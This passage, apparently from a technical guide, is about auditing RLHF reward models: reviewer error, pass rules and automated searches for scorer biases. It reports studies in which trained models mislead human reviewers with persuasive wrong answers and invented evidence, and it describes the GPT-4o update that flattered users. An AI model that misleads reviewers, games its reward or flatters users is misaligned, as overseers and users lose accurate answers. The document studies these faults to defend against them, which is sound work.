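These 200 answers can't replace the 200 random accepted ones, because answers to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. If each prompt has m answers and a share c of the variation in quality lies between prompts, the answers are worth only about

number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent ones. In the main data that Landesberg used, c was 0.81 for the reference scores. With four answers per prompt, 200 answers would be worth about 58, and the interval around an error rate would be nearly twice as wide.

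### When the reviewers are wrong

All these estimates assume that the reviewers' final labels are right. Reviewers in a hurry can miss a great deal, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They hired 35 people to check a model's answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students to check computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The reviewers didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of wrong answers that they accepted, on questions the model got wrong both times:

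| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but it made wrong answers about stories more convincing, with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers can be misled in the same way.

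In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned whether the training was realistic. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The policy saw only the beginning of each one, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the right answer. They had become suspicious when a simple count showed that the starting policy chose B on 88.5% of the two-option questions. Since the reward models couldn't tell which option was right, the policy could raise its reward only by sounding persuasive.

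Chandna and colleagues then retrained with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full stories, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy improved very little, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings.

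The original team replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, and that many developers have to shorten their inputs to save computing power. That is true of some real projects, but the original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the training as standard. The critique therefore considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

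Even before reinforcement learning, reviewers accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers about stories. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,800 words, so nobody could have read one properly in three minutes. Reviewers need enough time and access to sources, and people with the relevant knowledge should label technical answers.

Missed faults can change the estimates a lot. Suppose the reviewers never fail a good answer but miss 41% of the bad ones that the scorer accepted. The true share of bad answers among those accepted would then be 0.15 / 0.59, or about 25%, rather than the 15% they found. If their labels for the rejected answers are right, the false-positive rate rises from 20% to about 30%. Real reviewers might do better, but bad answers that the scorer accepted may also be harder than average for people to judge.

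The developer can measure the reviewers' miss rate by mixing in answers with known faults. Nagl describes a similar practice at exam boards, which hide scripts with known scores among the others to detect graders who have become too strict or too lenient. To test for vagueness, someone other than the reviewers could remove the essential detail from 30 good answers. If the reviewers pass six of them, they miss about 20% of such faults, with an interval of roughly 10% to 37%. The developer must exclude these planted answers when calculating the scorer's error rates.

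### Fixing the pass rule in advance

Developers should decide what counts as a pass before they see any results. By the time the review ends, they may have spent months on the scorer and booked the computers for training, which makes it easy to argue that 15% is acceptable. A rule might require all of the following:

- The upper end of the interval for bad accepted answers is below 10%. With 200 answers, this allows at most 11 bad ones.
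- The scorer accepts no more than a quarter of the answers with any one type of fault.
- The reviewers' kappa is at least 0.6 on each label. If it is lower, they revise the instructions and label the answers again.
- Someone investigates every concern that a reviewer writes down, even if the error rates look good.

These limits are examples, and the right ones depend on what the policy is for. The scorer in the example fails the first two requirements. A good scorer can also fail because the sample is small. If 5% of all accepted answers are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain more than 11 bad ones about 30% of the time. With 400 answers, the limit rises to 28, and the same scorer would fail only about 3% of the time.

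The last requirement exists because people sometimes notice a problem that the measurements don't cover. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on tests didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, then began to withdraw it within days.

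OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. It said it would block future launches over concerns about behaviour, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good.

The testers examined the model after it had been trained. An earlier review might have caught the problem, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy together by weakening the main reward signal. Reviewers who read answers scored by each signal separately could have missed this. When training will combine several rewards, reviewers should read answers ranked by the combined score, with each reward weighted as it will be in training.

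## Controlled tests and automated searches for scoring faults

Reading scored answers can reveal that a scorer accepts too many vague ones, but it can't show why. Counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ mainly in one feature, narrow down the cause. A language model can write them, so a developer can test thousands of answers instead of a few hundred.

Controlled tests still require a person to choose which feature to change. Automated searches are meant to avoid this by using a language model, or the scorer itself, to identify possible faults.

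### Testing for a known weakness

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs of answers whose correct ranking is known. For each pair, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the gap between the two scores into a confidence, the probability that the scorer gives to the better answer. It then alters the prompt or the answers in a way that shouldn't affect which answer is better, and recalculates the confidence.

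A scorer's confidence in the better answer can fall even though it still ranks that answer first. Suppose the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.0, so the confidence is 73%. If swapping a few words for synonyms lowers the better answer's score to 1.4, the confidence falls to 60%, but measured accuracy stays the same.

The framework has ten alterations. Five affect the prompt:

- extra emphasis, such as quotation marks
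- stray spaces around punctuation
- a random username
- a random web link
- typing errors

The other five affect the answers:

- synonyms
- a longer version
- Markdown formatting
- a translation
- a longer, formatted translation

For N pairs, let d be the drop in confidence on each pair. The test calculates

effect size = mean of d / standard deviation of d

t = effect size × √N

To see how easily chance could produce such a t, the method flips the sign of each d at random and recalculates t, many times over. If the alteration had no systematic effect, a drop on any pair would be as likely as an equal rise, so the flipped versions show what luck alone can do. If c out of B flipped versions reach the observed t, then

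p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

A scorer fails only if the p-value is small and the effect size exceeds a chosen margin. Without the margin, a scorer tested on a large enough sample could fail because of a trivial drop.

### Running many tests at once

Testing 26 scorers on ten alterations each takes 260 tests on chat questions alone. If no scorer had any weakness, about 13 of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Zang and colleagues therefore use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

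Suppose ten alterations give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, plus five above 0.2. Without a correction, a developer would report five weaknesses. The standard correction compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k / 10. The fourth, 0.019, is below its limit of 0.020, but the fifth, 0.030, is above its limit of 0.025, so the developer reports four.

The version in the paper divides each limit by the estimated probability that the alteration is harmless. This raises the limits for groups of alterations that often do harm. If the estimate were one half for alterations to answers, the limit for the fifth value would double to 0.050, and such an alteration with a p-value of 0.030 would count as a weakness.

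On chat questions, 22 of the 26 scorers had at least one significant weakness. Changing the answers harmed scoring more than changing the prompts did, and synonyms and translation did the most harm. Scorers were much steadier on mathematics and code.

Two of the four scorers without a significant weakness were 27-billion-parameter Skywork models. Reward models trained on Skywork data, including one of that size, did poorly on average in the vagueness test by Bharadwaj and colleagues. None of the alterations in the ten tests makes an answer vaguer, so passing all ten is no evidence that a scorer scores vague answers properly.

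To test whether these weaknesses matter in training, Zang and colleagues took five scorers with low measured risk and five with high risk. They used each scorer to train one policy on clean data and another on data containing the alterations, then had GPT-5 compare the results. The higher a scorer's measured risk, the worse the policy trained on altered data tended to do relative to the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.881, where −1 is a perfect reverse order).

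The correlation is impressive, but choosing scorers from the two extremes makes it look stronger than it would across ordinary scorers. The audit also used the same alterations as the training. The experiment therefore shows that a scorer that handles certain alterations badly trains a worse policy when those alterations are present, but not that the audit predicts training results in general.

### Adapting the test to vagueness

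Developers can add a vagueness test to this framework more easily by altering the worse answer than the better one. Removing detail from the better answer should make the scorer less confident, so a drop in confidence would not reveal a fault.

The developer starts with pairs of correct answers in which one is more complete. A language model then replaces the detail in the less complete answer with broad statements, keeping its length, format and tone. This makes that answer worse, so a sound scorer's confidence that the more complete answer is better should rise or stay the same. If it drops, removing detail raised the edited answer's score.

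For the question about cooking chicken, the pair might be "74 °C at the thickest part, checked with a thermometer" and "74 °C in the middle of the meat". The vague version of the second is "A suitable temperature in the middle of the meat." Suppose the scorer gives the better answer 2.0, the worse answer 1.2 and the vague version 1.5. Replacing the worse answer with the vague version lowers the scorer's confidence in the better answer from 69% to 62%, although it still ranks the pair correctly.

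With 200 such pairs, an average drop of 4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 16 give an effect size of 0.25 and a t of 3.5. If 2 of 9,999 flipped versions reach that value, p is 0.0003. The developer needs about 155 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 at the 5% level. To test medicine, law and other subjects separately, the developer would need about that many pairs for each subject and would have to apply the correction for multiple tests.

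The developer should also run a placebo, in which the same language model paraphrases the worse answer without removing any detail. If this raises the score too, the scorer may be rewarding the rewriter's style. The double-rewrite method described earlier also addresses this problem. People should also check some of the rewrites for added headings or topics.

Confidence also barely responds to score changes when the gap between scores is large. If the better answer leads by 8 points and the vague version gains one, the confidence changes only from 99.97% to 99.91%. Reinforcement learning uses the raw scores, where a one-point gain could matter, so the developer should run the same test on those.

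### Searching for cues in the data

One low-effort way to look for unlisted faults is to search the preference data before testing any scorer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model read batches of examples without their labels and suggest surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The method runs the code on every example, keeps patterns with a significant link to the label, and checks that the link reappears in held-out data. It needs a language model and labelled data, but no further human annotation.

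Ravuru and Srivastava mostly studied text classifiers, but they also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. On safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly in the data they examined, with an odds ratio of 161. On questions about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. Markdown headers predicted the label on factual questions. On questions about following precise instructions, the search confirmed none of 95 candidate patterns.

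A scorer could exploit these cues, but the study didn't test whether any scorer does. In its work on classifiers, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but neither of the two models tested relied on it.

Vagueness did not appear in the results, and this kind of search is unlikely to find it, because one line of code can't easily check whether an answer has the details a question calls for. The search might find partial signs, such as an answer without any numbers.

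### Having a language model propose the faults

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for features that a scorer rewards but a careful reader wouldn't. A language model reads several scored answers to one prompt and suggests features that the high-scoring answers share. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. The search keeps features that raise the scorer's scores but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human reader, judges undesirable. It then generates variations on these features and repeats the process.

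The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. It covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, 10 of which held up on new prompts. The strangest find was that extra spaces between words, which few people would have thought to check, raised scores on questions about politics by 0.91 on average. The search reached this variation after trying spelling mistakes, which lowered scores by 0.40, and then doubled words, which lowered them by 0.76.

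Another candidate was an unsourced quotation from a named official, in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested invented detail directly. Adding it raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average, but Claude preferred the version with invented detail only 16% of the time.

The method needs nothing from the scorer except its scores, so a developer could use it on a scorer they can't open. Vagueness isn't among the 17 candidates, but there are two reasons why the search might have missed it:

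- Its instructions discourage features that require major changes to an answer, and replacing all the concrete detail is a major change.
- It discards any feature that Claude doesn't dislike. LLM judges, including an earlier Claude model, chose vague answers more often than people did in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so the judge may share the fault.

The results also suggest testing each kind of prompt separately. Of seven formatting features, only bold text raised the reward model's scores on a broad mixture of prompts, but lists also raised them on requests for how-to guides.

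### Training a model to explain preferences

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons why a scorer preferred one answer to another. It tests each reason in both directions, with one edit that should raise an answer's score and another that should lower one. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", one proposed reason was that the preferred answer responded directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a low-scoring answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct response to the end of a high-scoring answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. The reason passed because both scores moved as predicted.

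The explainer learned first from 4,825 examples labelled by GPT-4o, then from comparisons between passing and failing reasons for another 4,000 pairs of answers. After this, 38–48% of its reasons passed in both directions, depending on the scorer and the explainer, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's own reasons. A reason passes however small the changes in score are, so about 25% would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. Many of the explainer's reasons are therefore still wrong, and some may have passed by chance.

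He and colleagues then looked for faults in a scorer called RM-Mistral-7B. This step used only 50 pairs of answers, though it relied on the thousands used in training. They kept a reason only if it passed both checks and the scorer had disagreed with people about that pair. Six faults emerged:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's context back to them
- broadening the scope of the answer
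- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Vagueness isn't on the list. The closest item is broadening the scope, because the vague answers in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues also covered more topics than the specific ones. A separate summary of this scorer's preferences, based on 100 pairs, lists concrete examples and evidence, which suggests that the scorer doesn't favour vagueness in general. But a search of only 50 pairs could miss a preference for vagueness. If vagueness decided 5% of the scorer's preferences, and the explainer found and confirmed it in 45% of those cases, there would still be a 32% chance of finding no example.

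The team also tried to repair three scorers by counterfactual data augmentation, mixing pairs that targeted these faults with ordinary ones. The table gives accuracy on a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models:

| Scorer | Original | Ordinary extra pairs only | Ordinary and targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX 8B | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
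| Skywork V2 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary extra data accounts for more than half of the improvement in all three scorers. The search was useful for the two older scorers, where targeting the faults added 3.1 and 2.5 points, but made almost no difference to the newest, where it added 0.4.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method at OpenAI that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable rubric. If a faithful rubric contained nothing about concrete detail, a developer would have good reason to test whether the reward model favors vague answers.

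### Using the scorer against itself

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the scorer to write answers that the scorer will misjudge, without starting from a description of the fault.

To find bad answers with high scores, the method starts with a policy trained on preference pairs with reversed labels, which tends to write bad answers. At each step it takes the policy's most likely next tokens, adds each one to the partial answer and has the scorer rate the result. It then picks the token with the highest value of

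score + α × log(probability of the token)

The second term keeps the text readable. To find good answers with low scores, the method starts with a normally trained policy and steers towards low scores instead. It counts a failure when an altered bad answer outscores the original good one, or an altered good answer scores below the original bad one.

This method needs preference pairs, the scorer's numerical scores and the policy's token probabilities, so it wouldn't work on a policy the developer can reach only through a chat window. On two datasets about helpfulness and safety, it found more good answers with wrongly low scores than random edits or prompting with a list of attributes did. It was only about as good as those simpler methods at finding bad answers with high scores, which matter more here.

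In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), Pathmanathan and Huang then ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the scorer ranked most confidently, and retrained the scorer with the failures added. The retrained scorers were more robust on average when a language model padded the answers, or capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words in them.

The robustness tests didn't include vagueness. A developer could adapt the search by starting with a policy instructed to give vague answers and steering it towards high scores. Somebody would have to read the results to check that the answers were still vague, because the steering might raise scores by adding detail.

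### What a benchmark score shows

RewardBench 2, released by Malik and colleagues in 2025, measures how often a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones. Most of its questions have one good answer and three worse ones, so choosing at random would score 25%. A high score is useful evidence that a reward model can tell these kinds of answers apart. But Skywork-V2-8B led the benchmark and still gave higher scores to text with extra spaces and invented details. The benchmark score is an average over six kinds of question, so it can't reveal a fault that few of the test answers contain.

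One of the six, called Ties, tests scoring models on questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". Ordinary pairs don't test this. A model's result depends on whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Suppose a scorer gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.8, "indigo" 1.1 and "brown" 0.9, and only "brown" is wrong. Every right answer outscores "brown", but "indigo" does so by only 0.2, while "red" outscores "indigo" by 0.9 even though both are right. The scorer's preferences among right answers are arbitrary, and a policy trained with it would learn to say "red".

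The same idea would suit a test for vagueness, in which equally specific answers should score about the same and vague ones clearly lower. But Ties compares right answers with wrong ones, so a good result doesn't show how a scorer would rate a vague answer such as "a warm colour". Ravuru and Srivastava also found that surface cues remain in Ties, with length still predicting the label at an odds ratio of 2.0.

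Rankings also leave out the size of the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every score by the same number leaves a scorer's accuracy unchanged but can change what it teaches. Under the standard objective with its KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

P(answer) ∝ Pref(answer) × exp(score / β)

When β is 0.5 and a vague answer scores 0.5 more than a specific one, the vague answer's probability relative to the specific one grows by a factor of e^1, or about 2.7. Doubling every score raises that factor to e^2, or about 7.4, but doesn't change the benchmark score because the rankings stay the same.

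They also cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model that scored highest on the original RewardBench trained the weakest policy. A benchmark is a reasonable way to discard poor scorers, but the rest need testing on answers from the policy that will be trained.

### Why a repaired scorer needs a second audit

A repair can remove one fault and make a policy exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork-V2-8B and subtracting a penalty for length:

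reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used three values of λ (0, 4 and 8), with four training runs for each.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

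The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the average length would have considered the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the training alone didn't cause the decline.

A likely reason is that hedges make answers longer. At the strongest setting, the length penalty lowers the score by 0.8 points for a ten-token expression of doubt, and reward models already tend to give higher scores to answers without one. Concrete detail also adds length, so a length penalty might encourage short, vague answers too, but the study didn't measure vagueness.

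Length is also linked to sycophancy. In 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. Favouring short answers could therefore favour sycophancy, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

### When a correction works only on the audit data

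The team also tested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

The result was very different for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same prompt. After the correction, all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics questions, all five models tested favoured longer answers after the same correction, and the four recent ones did so more strongly than before.

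In an invented example, scores across all prompts rise by 0.6 for every extra 100 words, partly because the prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high-scoring ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the rise is only 0.2. Subtracting 0.6 per 100 words removes the overall trend, but within each prompt the score now falls by 0.4 per 100 words, twice as fast as it rose before.

On AlpacaEval, the correction lowered the win rate of the selected answers for two reward models and raised it for two others. On the mathematics questions, it lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points. Lamparth and Fein also retested the method from their earlier paper, which removes a bias by projecting out a direction in the reward model's internal vectors. That method still improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

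No test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove it by constructing four starting policies for which the same repaired scorer gives identical audit results, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up a new bias, and two don't improve, one because of a new bias and the other because the repair went too far. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, but in a survey of 30 published repairs, the team found none that reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

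Repairs that target a list of faults can miss or worsen faults that aren't on it. For example, *BiasReducer* adjusts only the weights of a reward model's final layer, to reduce its reliance on predefined attributes such as length and confidence. If vagueness isn't on the list, the method has no direct way to correct it, and reducing the influence of other attributes could increase vagueness's influence on the score.

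### Running the second audit

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the repaired scorer in best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two policies from different model families. Applied to a repair for vagueness, the audit could work like this:

1. Each policy writes 16 answers to each of 200 prompts that the developer didn't use in the repair.
2. The original scorer and the repaired one each pick the best answer to every prompt.
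3. Reviewers who don't know which scorer picked which answer label the picks for correctness, vagueness, stated confidence and sycophancy. Software records their length and formatting.
4. The developer compares the two sets of picks for each policy.

Suppose a repair cuts vague picks from 30% to 12% but raises picks with invented details from 5% to 14%. The repaired scorer would pass the original vagueness test, but the second audit would show that it has started to reward specific answers whether or not they are true. This is a realistic danger, since Skywork-V2-8B already rewarded invented detail before anyone tried to make it reward specific answers.

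Best-of-16 is a fairly mild test. Reinforcement learning can push a policy much further from where it began, so the developer should also use a scorer that passes in a short training run and take the same measurements before and after. The developer should then repeat the open-ended searches on the repaired scorer, because these measurements can detect a new bias only in the features they cover.
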